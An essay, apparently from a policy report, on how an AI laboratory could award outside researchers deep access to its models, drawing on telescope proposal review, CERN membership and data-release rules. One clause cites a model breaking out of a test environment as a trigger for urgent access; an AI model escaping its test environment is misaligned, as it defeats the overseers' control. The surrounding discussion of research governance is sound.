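Suppose an AI laboratory offers 20 deep-access places a year and receives 160 applications. That is eight for each place, close to Hubble's ratio. Each place gives one team 12 weeks of access to a model's activations and to a version of the model without refusal training.

The laboratory keeps four places for urgent safety questions and awards the other 16 in quarterly rounds. If applications arrive evenly, each round has 40 applications for four places. The reserve lowers an ordinary applicant's chance of success from 12.5% to 10%.

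A panel of ten outside reviewers handles each round. With five reviews per application, each panellist grades 20, which takes 10 to 15 hours at the pace Webb's reviewers report. The panel then discusses the top 14. Each member has already read about half of those and needs another four or five hours to read the rest. At 20 minutes per application, the meeting lasts almost five hours. Each panellist therefore spends 18 to 25 hours in total. The year's four panels need about 730 to 1,000 hours between them, or 45 to 62 hours for every place awarded. AI applications might take longer to judge than astronomical ones, at least at first, because reviewers have less experience of what deep access can achieve.

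Two of the urgent places could work like Webb's discretionary time. Applicants would have to show that their question arose after the last round and would lose much of its value by the next, as when users report a dangerous behaviour in a model that millions of people use. The other two could go to standing plans like the asteroid proposal. A team would agree its methods, contract and security checks in advance, and get access when a defined event occurred, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, as in the Hugging Face case. Any unused urgent places would go to the last round of the year.

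The laboratory could guarantee one place in each round to a newcomer, meaning a team whose leader has never had deep access at any frontier AI company. The panel would rank all the applications together. If no newcomer came in the top four, the highest-ranked one would replace the team in fourth place. The guarantee might rarely be needed. In Webb's Cycle 5, 46% of the successful leaders had never led a Webb project before, though many were presumably experienced astronomers.

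The timetable needs the most change. The Webb dates below come from the schedule that STScI (2026) announced for Cycle 6, counted from the original deadline of September 30.

| Step | Webb, Cycle 6 | Invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers receive the applications | Week 5 | Week 1 |
| Panel meets | Weeks 18 and 19 | Week 4 |
| Applicants hear the result | Weeks 24 to 25 | Week 5 |
| Access can begin | Week 39 | Week 6 |

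If a model comes out just after a deadline and stays in service for a year, a team waits 13 weeks for the next deadline, spends six weeks on the decision and preparation, and then works for 12 weeks. The team finishes in week 31, which leaves 21 weeks for follow-up before the model is retired.

Six weeks is realistic only if the laboratory publishes its standard contract with the call and starts security checks on the 14 teams whose proposals will be discussed before the panel meets. Applicants should also propose a question and a type of model, and specify a version only if the question requires it. An approved project could then move to a newer model if the laboratory retired the old one.

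The laboratory could easily adopt some of Webb's other routes to access. A team that wants to reanalyse activations or transcripts saved from earlier projects does not need one of the 20 places, so the laboratory could approve many such projects and offer this option to teams that narrowly missed a place. It could guarantee a place to outsiders who build shared tools for the programme, just as Webb's instrument builders receive guaranteed observing time. A study that follows a model through training might need three consecutive places, and it would probably lose to three shorter projects unless the laboratory set places aside for long studies.

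### Wasted effort, caution and rivals

Applicants do most of the work in a competition. If each of the 160 applications takes 40 hours to write, the teams spend 6,400 hours, including 5,760 on the 144 applications that fail in the ordinary rounds. Losing applicants may improve their ideas or reuse the text, but much of the work produces nothing. The laboratory could first ask for a one-page outline that takes five hours, then invite three teams per place to write the rest. Total writing time would fall to about 2,480 hours. The extra stage would add perhaps two weeks, and reviewers with only a page to read may favour ideas they already recognise.

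Reviewing proposals for telescope time can take as long as the observing itself. If each of Webb's 3,639 Cycle 6 proposals received five reviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the first reading would take about 9,100 to 13,600 hours, more than the 7,700 hours of observing on offer. STScI has moved most proposals requesting 20 to 50 hours to panels whose members grade separately and never meet. It has also warned Cycle 6 applicants that they may have to review proposals in Cycle 7, a step towards distributed review, in which applicants judge one another's proposals.

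Generative AI could make this worse by making applications easier to write. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz note that the astronomers who led the most Cycle 5 proposals won nothing, and they tell applicants not to treat the process as a lottery. An AI laboratory's applicants will use these tools more than most astronomers do, so it would be wise to limit each leader to one application per round.

Heavy demand can also make a panel cautious. Suppose five reviewers grade two proposals, where 1 is the best grade. The first gets 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, and the second gets five 2s. Three reviewers think the first could transform its field, but it averages 2.2 and ranks below the second, which averages 2.0. When only one application in ten or eighteen succeeds, two doubtful reviewers are usually enough to get a proposal rejected. Webb's acceptance rates are published by size and subject but don't separate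 risky projects from safe ones, so they can't be used to tell how often this happens.

Webb also offers few chances to test an uncertain idea quickly. In 2024, STScI invited small pilot observations under a new kind of discretionary proposal (STScI, 2024). It later withdrew the invitation, and its *JWST Cycle 4 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* bars pilot and test programmes from discretionary time. An AI laboratory can run extra copies of its model, so it could offer two-week trials to teams whose applications divided the panel, provided the trials need little help from staff.

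The people best able to judge a proposal are often working on the same problem, so they may mark down a rival or borrow an unpublished idea. STScI has rules on competitors to address the risk of bias, but a panellist may not declare a conflict with a whole area of research, because the panel would then lose its experts. To protect unpublished ideas, STScI tells reviewers to delete all files after the review and forbids them to upload proposals to generative AI tools.

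One result from Cycle 5 suggests that such rules may not be enough. When panellists' proposals went to another panel, 18 of 215 (8%) succeeded, about the same rate as everyone else's. When they went to the panellist's own panel, 7 of 28 (25%) succeeded. If those 28 had only the average chance of success, seven or more would succeed in about one cycle in a hundred. The numbers are small, and those proposals may have been better. But colleagues might also favour work close to their own interests, or recognise a panellist's project when that person leaves the meeting.

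The invented laboratory could avoid this problem by barring applicants from reviewing in the same round. With four rounds a year, an expert can apply in one and review in another. The laboratory would also need a broader definition of a conflict of interest than an observatory does, covering employees of competing AI companies and people who own shares in the laboratory or earn consultancy income from it.

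### Proposals that test the company's own claims

STScI keeps a great deal of control over what it describes as peer review. According to its *JWST Peer Review Guide*, STScI staff choose the panellists and assign the proposals. They also decide which discretionary requests are urgent and whether observations are technically feasible, and the director makes the final decisions. Astronomers can accept this because the institute has no stake in what the observations show.

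Suppose a team applies to test the company's public claim that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. If the company had STScI's powers, it could block the project without objecting to its purpose. It could pick reviewers who prefer basic research, decide that the question isn't urgent, or say that no engineer is free to switch off the filters. Some of the reasons it gave might be true, but the applicants would have no way to tell.

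STScI's conflict rules require that people who grade a proposal have no direct or indirect interest in the outcome. A company and its employees have such an interest in any test of the company's claims, so as ordinary panellists they would have to leave the meeting.

The company should still have a role, because only its staff know whether an experiment would work on their systems or expose the weights. They can supply those facts without ranking the applications. In the invented laboratory, an outside body such as a research funder or a scientific society would appoint the panel and screen urgent requests. The company would see the top-ranked applications in week five. It could object in writing on grounds listed in the call, such as security, users' privacy or a lack of capacity, but would then have to propose the nearest experiment it could support. The panel would judge whether the objection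 fitted the listed grounds.

Because a company would bear the consequences of a leak, it could reasonably keep a final veto on security grounds alone. It should then list each veto in an annual report, along with the number of applications in each category that the panel recommended and the number of those that the company refused. If it refused one in twenty projects on how models represent grammar but half of those testing its safety claims, readers would have reason to ask whether it was using the veto to avoid scrutiny.

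The figures would not include proposals that nobody wrote. Researchers who hope for another place next year may decide not to propose a project that could embarrass the company. The laboratory could partly remedy this by adopting separate pools, as Webb does, and reserving four of its 16 ordinary places for tests of published claims. Those proposals would then compete only with one another, and the company could not fill the programme with less awkward research. Some researchers might still hold back because the company would control their access in later years.

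When the company has no particular stake in the answer to a research question, it could probably organise the review panel itself, much as STScI does, with outside reviewers and published rules.

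## Testing whether selection is fair and repeatable

A selection process can be biased, so that women or newcomers, for example, consistently do worse than they should. It can also be noisy, so that a proposal's success depends on which reviewers read it. Astronomers have measured both problems across tens of thousands of telescope proposals, and an AI company could run most of the same tests.

### Hiding names at Hubble

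Until 2018, reviewers of Hubble proposals could see who had written them. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) examined about 9,400 proposals from ten annual cycles and found that 23.5% of those led by men succeeded, compared with 18.1% of those led by women. The gap in any single cycle could have been chance, but men had the higher success rate in all ten, which would happen about once in a thousand times if both groups had equal prospects.

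The gap was concentrated among senior astronomers. In the last two of those cycles, women who had earned their doctorates since 2000 succeeded slightly more often than men of the same generation (22.9% against 20%). Among older astronomers, women succeeded 11.8% of the time and men 21.9%. Panels with more women were no more even-handed. Reid suspected that much of the gap arose in panel discussions, because women's proposals fared worse there than in the initial grading, but the difference was small.

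STScI tried milder remedies first. In 2013 it warned panellists about unconscious bias, and the gap in that cycle shrank to less than two percentage points, although 96% of the panellists who answered a survey said the warning had not affected them. For the next cycle it took the leader's name off the front page and replaced first names with initials. In 2018 it adopted dual-anonymous review, in which neither proposers nor reviewers know the other's identity until the review is over. Applicants could no longer point to their own past successes to support their case. Reid had warned that in a small field a list of references might still reveal a team's identity.

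In the first anonymous cycle, women had a success rate of 8.7% and men 8.0%. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020), using figures from Strolger and Natarajan (2019), reports that women had not had the higher rate in any of the previous 18 years. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men had the higher rate again in the next three cycles, and the last two rows below show the averages it gives.

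| Hubble cycles | Men | Women | Men's success rate relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, names visible | 23.5% | 18.1% | 30% higher |
| 22–25, names less prominent | 25.1% | 22.2% | 13% higher |
| 26–29, dual-anonymous | 16.2% | 14.8% | 9% higher |

Most of the narrowing came before STScI hid the names, so anonymity can't explain all of it. A younger generation of women was applying, and panels had already heard the warnings. But competition became much tougher after 2018, and without anonymity the gap might have grown. Reid had found the widest gaps in two cycles when new instruments caused a rush of applications, perhaps because panels under pressure fall back on established names.

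Johnson and Kirk (2020) looked at the grades that individual reviewers gave. According to *Gender Systematics in the NRAO Proposal Review System* (2021), they found that male reviewers ranked women's proposals lower than men's before the change but not after it. This is better evidence about the cause than overall success rates, though it still compares different proposals from different years.

The effect on newcomers looks larger but is harder to determine. *ESA Science Programme Missions* reports that the success rate of early-career scientists rose from about 5% to about 30%, with many more first-time leaders. A 30% success rate would be almost double the overall average, so the figure probably describes newcomers' share of the winning proposals.

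Results differed at ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, which randomised the order of applicants' names in 2019 and hid them completely from 2021. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, found that the most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage, but first-time leaders still ranked below average. Anonymity can stop reviewers from rewarding reputation, but it doesn't make newcomers better at writing proposals.

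An AI laboratory could easily hide applicants' names from the panel, since its security staff can check identities after the applications have been ranked. Anonymity would also help protect teams known for criticising the company. But the laboratory would struggle to show from success rates that the change had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Hubble's original one, it would need roughly 900 applications from men and 900 from women. The invented laboratory, with 160 applications a year, would need more than eleven years to collect them. It would learn more quickly by having two groups of reviewers grade the same applications, with only one group seeing the names, and comparing the grades.

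### Would a second panel choose the same proposals?

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) runs several large telescopes in Chile. In *Peer-review under review*, Patat (2018) analysed more than 140,000 grades that about 500 reviewers gave to almost 15,000 ESO proposals over eight years. Six reviewers graded each panel's proposals separately before meeting. Patat studied these first grades because reviewers' opinions are no longer independent after a discussion.

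The main measure was the share of proposals in one reviewer's top quarter that another reviewer on the same panel also placed in the top quarter. This share was 34%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. About 18% of one reviewer's top quarter was in the other's bottom quarter. In the middle of the ranking, agreement was barely better than chance.

Panels agree with each other more than individual reviewers do because averaging cancels some of the differences between reviewers. No two ESO panels had read the same proposals, so Patat split each panel of six into two groups of three in every possible way and compared the groups' rankings. The two groups had 43% of their top-quarter proposals in common.

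Patat estimated the agreement between full panels using a model in which each proposal has a "true grade", the average that a very large number of reviewers would give. The model adds a random error to the true grade to get each reviewer's opinion, then converts that opinion to the reviewer's own grading scale. The only adjustable number is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true grades. A value of 1.7 fitted the data best, which means that reviewers differed more about the same proposal than proposals differed in quality.

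| Reviewers on each panel | Share of the top quarter that two panels have in common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 6 | about 55% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 100 | 86% |

The model also matched the result of an experiment outside astronomy. In 2014, the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, secretly sent 166 papers to two committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other also accepted 43%. Patat's model, set to three reviewers per paper, predicted the same figure.

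One objection is that proposals have no true grade. Patat himself gives the example of a request to measure star positions during a solar eclipse, which a panel would have ranked very highly in 1916 and poorly today. Merrifield and Saari, whose alternative to panels is described below, also argued that this kind of review has no objectively right answer. If so, two panels can choose different projects of equal merit without harming science. But applicants may still lose a year of work because of which reviewers they were assigned.

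Discussion removes little of the noise in reviewers' rankings. Carpenter and Corvillón used ALMA's old panel records to measure how often two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order. They agreed 56 to 57% of the time before meeting and 63 to 71% afterwards, where chance would give 50%. The higher figures only measure agreement within a panel, whose members have heard the same arguments. Reid cites the few earlier comparisons between separate panels, in which the final lists of approved proposals overlapped by 50 to 60%.

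### Just above and just below the line

In Patat's model, a proposal that truly belongs in the top quarter is ranked there 64% of the time. A proposal from the second quarter is ranked there 26% of the time, and an exactly average one 14%. A good proposal that fails once is well worth resubmitting, even unchanged, because two attempts before separate panels would give a top-quarter proposal an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

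The cut-off is so uncertain because reviewers' grades are imprecise. A single ESO reviewer's grade had a typical error of 0.57 on the five-point scale, and averaging five reviewers' grades reduces this to about 0.25. The two proposals in the previous section that averaged 2.0 and 2.2 were therefore indistinguishable on those grades, yet a panel that strictly followed the ranking would accept one and reject the other.

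Selection is less repeatable when a programme accepts a smaller share of applications. Patat's groups of three reviewers agreed on only 22% of the top tenth, and he found no sign of a small set of outstanding proposals that every panel would recognise. The invented laboratory chooses four applications out of 40. If five reviewers read each application, a second panel would probably pick only one or two of the same four.

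Doubling the number of reviewers from five to ten would raise agreement on the top quarter from 53% to 62%, but for the laboratory's 160 applications it would take another 400 to 600 hours of reading a year. The gain seems too small to justify the time. It would be better to measure the noise by splitting each panel's existing grades in two, as Patat did, which takes almost no extra work. The laboratory could then tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came and how much the reviewers disagreed, and let those who narrowly missed reapply without rewriting their applications.

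### Applicants as reviewers

*Telescope Time Without Tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposed distributed peer review, which shares the work of reviewing proposals among all the applicants, to reduce the burden on panels. Panels of five or six astronomers had to read a huge number of proposals, while some of their colleagues avoided the work or did it so badly that nobody asked them again.

The Gemini Observatory was an early adopter. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a trial in which Canadian applicants to the observatory volunteered to rank proposals. Their combined ranking correlated somewhat with the regular committee's, and the two agreed fairly well on the weakest proposals. The trial couldn't test agreement on the best ones because the leaders of the committee's favourites had not taken part. One person declined because the proposal seemed certain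 to win time anyway.

ESO ran a stronger test, described in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020). Applicants reviewed 172 proposals that ESO's regular panels were also judging. The two methods agreed about as well as two panels would, so replacing the panel did not make the results detectably less consistent. Software could also predict from researchers' writing how well they knew a proposal's subject, which makes it practical to match thousands of proposals to reviewers.

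ALMA has gone furthest. By 2019 it needed 158 panellists, each reading about 100 proposals. After a pilot with 249 proposals, it adopted the new method for most proposals in 2021 and for nearly all of them a year later. Only its large programmes, about 2% of submissions, still go to a panel. The procedure has five steps:

1. The leader of each proposal names one member of the team as a reviewer.
2. Software assigns that person ten proposals close to their expertise, so that each proposal receives ten reviews.
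3. The reviewer ranks the ten from best to worst and writes comments. If the reviews don't arrive, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal.
4. Reviewers can read one another's anonymous comments and change their minds. They change only 6.5% of the ranks.
5. ALMA combines the ranks into one list and sends each team all ten reviews.

Carpenter and Corvillón compared five years of this system with eight years of panels, covering more than 20,000 proposals. The top 15% of proposals covered the same breadth of topics under both systems. Disagreement among reviewers was almost identical to that among panellists before a meeting, but it was more visible, with about 26% of proposals receiving both the best and the worst possible rank. The comparison is weaker because ALMA hid applicants' names at the same time as it changed the reviewers. It also concerns broad patterns, which can be similar even when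 two systems choose different proposals. The smaller ESO experiment is more informative on that point.

The easiest way for reviewers to exploit the method is to do as little as possible, for example by summarising a proposal without criticising it or pasting the same remarks into several reviews. When ALMA asked reviewers to judge other people's comments, they rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. At that rate, with ten reviews per proposal, about 65% of teams would receive at least one low-quality review. Students' reviews were as good as professors'.

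A reviewer can also mark down rivals. At ALMA this has little effect because the ten proposals a reviewer ranks are a tiny fraction of the roughly 1,600 competing, and moving one from first place to last changes its average by less than one rank. But in the invented laboratory's rounds, ten applications would be about a quarter of those competing for four places. Observatories could discourage dishonest rankings by rewarding reviewers who come close to the consensus, but reviewers would then try to guess what others will like, and unusual proposals would rank lower.

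Distributed review therefore suits programmes with hundreds or thousands of applicants, such as a company's grants of API credits. It would be risky for allocating a few deep-access places, and it would expose unpublished ideas to many more competitors than a panel does.

### Proposals and reviews written by AI

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI one-page plans for eight research projects. Each project had four plans, one written by a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic and the other three by ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models from mid-2025. Four senior scientists graded the plans without knowing who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

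Two newer AI models graded the same plans and scored the AI-written ones about a point higher. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave the human plans 3.59 on average and the AI plans between 4.25 and 4.63. Both models also correctly identified every plan as human or AI-written, while the scientists recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones.

The preference may partly come from the grading scheme, which awarded points for listing tools and addressing risks. The AI reviews described exhaustive tool lists and stock paragraphs on risk as signs of AI writing. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight human plans, each a page long. But a one-point bonus would be very large in a competition where 0.2 points can decide the outcome, and applicants would soon learn to write for the AI reviewers. Liu and colleagues advise caution. A laboratory that sells an AI model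 has a further reason for it, because its model might favour applicants who used it.

Other researchers are building AI systems to review telescope proposals. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that assess a proposal's novelty and feasibility and then check their own review. It reports 87% accuracy in identifying proposals that had been accepted. This result doesn't show whether the system could replace a panel, because a program that approved nearly everything would also identify most of the accepted proposals, and past decisions are a poor standard when a second panel would have reversed many of them. AI may be more useful for checking reviews, such as by flagging copied comments among the roughly 16,000 that ALMA receives each year.

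### Ranking, lottery or queue

If reviewers can't reliably separate applications near the cutoff, a programme could choose among those by lottery. Patat cites Gillies (2014), who would make the whole selection by lottery because peer review favours mainstream research. Patat's figures suggest that this would lose too many of the best proposals. A panel of six places 64% of the truly top-quarter proposals in its own top quarter, whereas a lottery would select 25% of them and the same share of the worst.

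OpenAI has used both a lottery and a queue for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, the programme that gives scientists free use of its models. It opened applications on July 29, 2026, for a first wave of 10,000 seats, or individual accounts. Each successful researcher could invite four collaborators, so the more than 13,000 applications OpenAI had received by August 10 were for up to 65,000 seats. It closed the round, put later applicants on a waiting list, and announced a lottery among the eligible applicants who had already applied. If all of them were eligible, each applicant's chance was between about 15%, if every team wanted five seats, and 77%, if everyone applied alone.

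In November OpenAI switched to first come, first served. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered 50,000 new grants from November 23, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. OpenAI emailed instructions to qualifying people on the waiting list before applications opened, so they didn't have to race for a place.

The programme gives participants a research tool but no deeper access for studying models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires applicants to be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers with a publication in the past three years in one of seven broad scientific fields. These fields do not include law or the social sciences. It also allows OpenAI to study how participants use ChatGPT.

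Neither method required OpenAI to judge thousands of research plans, which was sensible because the accounts are nearly identical, each costs the company little, and a mistaken award does no great harm. A queue takes the least work to run and gives people an immediate answer, but it favours those who hear the news early and are free when applications open. This bias matters less as the number of accounts approaches the number of applicants. A lottery gives everyone who applies by the deadline the same chance, though several members of one team may each enter unless the rules forbid it.

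A lottery could also help a company measure how access affects research. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so the company could follow both groups and compare their work. Under merit ranking, the winners might have published more even without access.

Some ranking seems necessary for deep-access places, with a draw for close calls, because these places are few, costly and potentially dangerous, and a poorly designed project wastes an engineer's time as well as a place. In each round, the invented laboratory's panel could accept its two highest-ranked applications and reject those it considered unsound or clearly weaker. It would then fill the other two places by a draw from, say, the next six. Patat's results mean that luck would partly determine even the top two, but the panel's information would still influence the selection.

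The draw would have to be public, for example using national lottery numbers from a date announced in advance, and the outside panel, not the company, would have to choose the six. These safeguards would prevent anyone from using a trivial difference in grades as an excuse to reject a team that wanted to test the company's claims.

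## Who sees the data first: membership, exclusive periods and open release

Once a programme has chosen its researchers, it has to decide who else may see their data, and when. Most observatories give the winning team exclusive access for a period, then open the data to everyone. In particle physics, the people who built and run the detector keep most of the data to themselves for years, and an outsider who wants new data usually has to join them.

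### Membership at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring. Groups of institutes propose whole experiments there, rather than applying for a few hours on an existing instrument as astronomers do with a telescope. A committee of scientists questions the groups about each experiment's physics, design and cost, and advises CERN's management. The groups behind ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments, submitted letters of intent in 1992 and recorded their first collisions in 2009.

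A university that wants to use the data joins the collaboration, the group of institutes that runs the detector. The university pays a share of the costs, and its staff do service work such as watching over the detector at night or maintaining software. According to the Max Planck Institute for Physics' *OTP Overview*, the institute's 32 ATLAS authors each had to do about 14 eight-hour shifts in 2016, plus expert work equal to about 90 more, which together make up nearly half a working year. ATLAS also considers this work when it chooses speakers for conferences.

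Newcomers to ATLAS must complete an approved technical project before their names appear on papers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* lists tasks such as software development and processing signals from one part of the detector. *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025) reports more than 6,000 active members, including over 2,500 authors. Papers list authors alphabetically, so a physicist who calibrated sensors gets the same formal credit as the one who made the final plot.

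Members of a collaboration get its data, their colleagues' expertise and a say in what it publishes. They learn about the detector's faults before interpreting its results, and have a reason to object to weak papers because their names will be on them. But they can't publish their own analysis of unreleased data without the collaboration's consent. ATLAS Collaboration (2020) acknowledged that approval can be "long and sometimes painful" and may take longer than a student's time on the experiment. It also opposed publishing the internal notes that document each analysis, partly because this would favour analysts over people who do other essential work. A physicist outside ATLAS who reads a new result and doubts it therefore can't rerun the analysis.

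The ATLAS Collaboration's *Collaborating with ATLAS* describes a "short-term association", which can include access to data, for outsiders with special expertise, such as theorists or computer scientists. A written proposal must explain what the outsider offers and how ATLAS would benefit, and the experiment's executive board must endorse it. The association covers only the proposed work. This seems a sensible way to bring in a specialist, but someone who suspected ATLAS of a mistake might find it hard to show how ATLAS would benefit.

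### How physicists check their own results

Since outsiders can't check fresh results, the collaborations must catch their own mistakes. Analysts may look for errors when an answer seems wrong and stop looking when it seems right. To prevent this, many teams use blind analysis. They develop their method on simulated collisions and on real data from outside the region where a new particle would show up, and they look at the data in that region only after settling the method. CMS followed this rule in its 2012 search for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles mass. Colleagues who did not work on an analysis then question the team, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft.

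CERN also has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, on the same ring. They use different magnets and sensors, and separate teams analyse their data without showing each other unfinished results. On July 4, 2012, both teams announced a new particle of about the same mass, roughly 133 times that of a proton. Each team estimated the odds of such a strong signal arising by chance at about one in a few million. Because the two results agreed, a fault in one detector or one team's software was a very unlikely explanation.

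These checks catch different errors, and each misses some. In 2011 physicists on OPERA, an experiment in an underground laboratory in Italy, reported neutrinos that apparently travelled faster than light. Their blind analysis could not reveal a loose fibre-optic cable in the timing system. They later found the cable, and a second detector in the same laboratory measured a speed consistent with that of light. Two detectors can also be wrong together, as in December 2015, when ATLAS and CMS both reported a modest surplus of photon pairs that hinted at a much heavier particle. The surplus vanished when they collected more data. The two experiments also share an accelerator and much of the theory and simulation behind their analyses, so a mistake there could mislead both.

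### What CERN releases, and when

CERN (2020) set out a common policy for the LHC experiments. It divides their data into four levels.

| Level | Contents | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published results | Papers that anyone can read, with extra data for reinterpreting them | On publication |
| 2. Teaching data | Simplified samples, not suitable for research | When each experiment chooses |
| 3. Reconstructed data | Calibrated records of collisions, with simulated data, software and worked examples | Starting within five years of the end of a running period |
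| 4. Raw data | The detector's original output | Only representative samples, if the experiment agrees |

The collaborations took about a year to agree on the policy and, according to CERN (2023), spent nearly all of that time discussing Level 3. Raw data were less contentious because hardly anyone could use them. Even individual members have no general access to them, since each collaboration reconstructs the data centrally.

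The five-year target counts from the end of a running period. The LHC's second running period lasted from 2015 to 2018, so its earliest data could be eight years old before any release began. A collaboration may also hold data back while its members are still analysing them, and the policy sets no limit on how long. The full datasets are due only when the collaboration closes, and CERN plans to run the LHC into the 2040s.

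Once the data are public, however, outsiders can publish without anyone's consent. They must cite the data and make clear that the collaboration did not write the paper, and they alone are responsible for its claims. CERN warns that outsiders will lack the practical knowledge that members have built up over decades.

### An early analysis by outsiders

In November 2014, CMS released research-grade data from 2010, apparently the first such release by any particle physics experiment. The theorist Jesse Thaler of MIT and four colleagues used the data to study jets, the narrow sprays of particles that fly out of collisions. In *Jet Substructure Studies with CMS Open Data* (Tripathee, Xue and colleagues, 2017), they measured how each jet's energy divides between its two main branches. The results agreed well with three standard simulation programs and reasonably well with the group's own calculations.

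Getting that far was hard. The group downloaded about 20 million collisions, of which fewer than 800,000 were usable for the study. The official software took about ten minutes to load each time the group tested a change to the code. The documentation was scattered over web pages, lectures and theses, some of it behind CERN's login. The files also gave a total for the amount of data collected that was almost ten times the official figure, and the group learned only later that this was a known flaw.

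Two gaps in the released data affected the science. The group wanted to test its method by reproducing a published CMS result, but some of the collisions it needed were in a different dataset, and it was not confident it could merge the two. CMS had also released no simulated data to show how the detector distorts what it measures. Without simulated data, the group could not say whether the good agreement was "robust or merely accidental". The group also relied on advice from CMS and ATLAS physicists, so even this independent analysis depended on insiders' willingness to help.

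Tripathee and colleagues thought that members should analyse the data first, because only people who know the detector can calibrate it and because physicists need a reason to join. They wanted worked examples, simulated data and a named contact for outsiders' questions. CMS included simulated data with its next release, in 2016, and CERN's policy is now to provide both simulated data and worked examples for all Level 3 data. The reference list of *Analyzing N-point Energy Correlators Inside Jets with CMS Open Data* (2022) includes later papers that use the data to search for new particles and to test whether jets violate a basic symmetry. Thaler is an author of several of them, which suggests that the number of outside users grew slowly.

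### A head start at Hubble and Webb

Astronomers rarely wait that long. Observatories usually give the team that proposed an observation an exclusive period, during which nobody else may use the data. STScI's *Extensions of Exclusive Access Period* lists six months as the default for most Hubble programmes and 12 months for most on Webb. Large programmes and discretionary time, which the director reserves for urgent requests, get no exclusive period. The period starts separately for each visit to a target, so a team's early data can become public before the team has the rest.

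STScI rarely extends exclusive periods. It normally refuses when the work is part of a student's thesis or funding arrives late, but it has granted extensions when a project's leader took parental leave or a team member died. Shorter periods need almost no justification.

Some people want to abolish the head start. In August 2022 the White House ordered that data behind federally funded papers become public on publication, and NASA considered going further by releasing all data from its missions immediately. One argument for immediate release at Webb is that the telescope has a limited life. Smith (2015), NASA's programme scientist for Webb, noted that a 12-month exclusive period takes up a fifth of its five-year prime mission, and that archival data already produced more papers than new observations did on telescopes such as Hubble. STScI's Alessandra Aloisi told Bartels (2022), in *NASA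 may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data*, that immediate release would also help astronomers who lack the resources to apply for time.

The astronomer Jason Wright disputed that last point in Scientific American's *NASA’s Plan to Make JWST Data Immediately Available Will Hurt Astronomy*. He argued that poorly funded astronomers would lose protection for their own data and gain only data that others were already working on. Better-funded teams, with more time and staff, would usually finish first. Wright also expected hasty errors, and long hours that would be hardest on parents and students. Experience with Webb's early open data offered some support for his concerns. Popular Science's *JWST has changed the speed of discovery, for better or for worse* found that many astronomers described stressful working conditions, though they still considered the first results informative.

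STScI cut Hubble's exclusive period from 12 months to six for observations from late 2017 onward. Aloisi told Bartels that the change had gone smoothly, with no rise in informal complaints about rivals publishing first. This is weak evidence, because STScI had no formal process for complaints, and it is little guide to the effect of having no exclusive period.

The dispute has not produced a common rule. NASA's *SMD Science Information Policy (SPD-41a)*, in effect since December 2022, allows new missions no exclusive period, though they may normally take up to six months to calibrate and check data. Webb's exclusive period is harder to change because NASA's agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies specify a year. The STScI call for Cycle 6, issued in July 2026, kept the one-year period. By contrast, the US radio observatory NRAO's *Proprietary Periods and Observational Data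 Access* doubles the usual maximum from 12 to 24 months for proposals from the first semester of 2026.

Wright suggested two ways to protect a team's credit without keeping its data secret. Anyone who uses the team's unpublished data could be required either to offer the team co-authorship or to cite the proposal that produced the data. Neither is standard practice, and compulsory co-authors may not work well together.

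### Paying for privacy at light sources

Light sources are accelerators that make electrons give off intense X-rays, which researchers use to work out the structure of proteins, batteries and other materials. Universities and companies share these facilities, and some companies want to keep their results private.

At the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, researchers who intend to publish pay nothing for time on the machine. The facility's *User Information* explains that US law requires a fee for private work, to recover the facility's costs. To track which hours are private, the facility's procedure is for staff to post a form at the experiment when private work begins, remove it when that work ends, and bill for the time in between.

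In return for the fee, users at the Advanced Light Source, a similar facility in California, keep their results and may own their inventions, and the government has no rights to the data, according to the facility's *Proprietary and Non-proprietary Beamtime*. A drug company can study a protein without telling its competitors, and taxpayers do not pay for research they will never see. Free use is the weak point, because a researcher who intended to publish may drop the project when the result is dull.

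### Earned membership for AI researchers

An AI laboratory could make a similar arrangement to CERN's. Outside institutes would build test suites, maintain the interface for studying activations or document how models behave, and in return they would get lasting access, internal review and shared authorship. They would also learn the kind of practical detail that Thaler's group lacked, such as which filters were running when a model was tested.

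The main difficulty with membership is that an AI company would own the instrument and have a stake in many of the findings, whereas no single institute owns ATLAS or loses sales if a result disappoints. If members needed the company's consent to publish, as physicists need their collaboration's, the company could silence the people who understood the model best. The company could still comment on drafts and flag secrets, but members would need a right to publish conclusions it disliked. Requiring service work on CERN's scale would also exclude small research groups, so the company would need to offer something like a short-term association, without the requirement that the project benefit the company.

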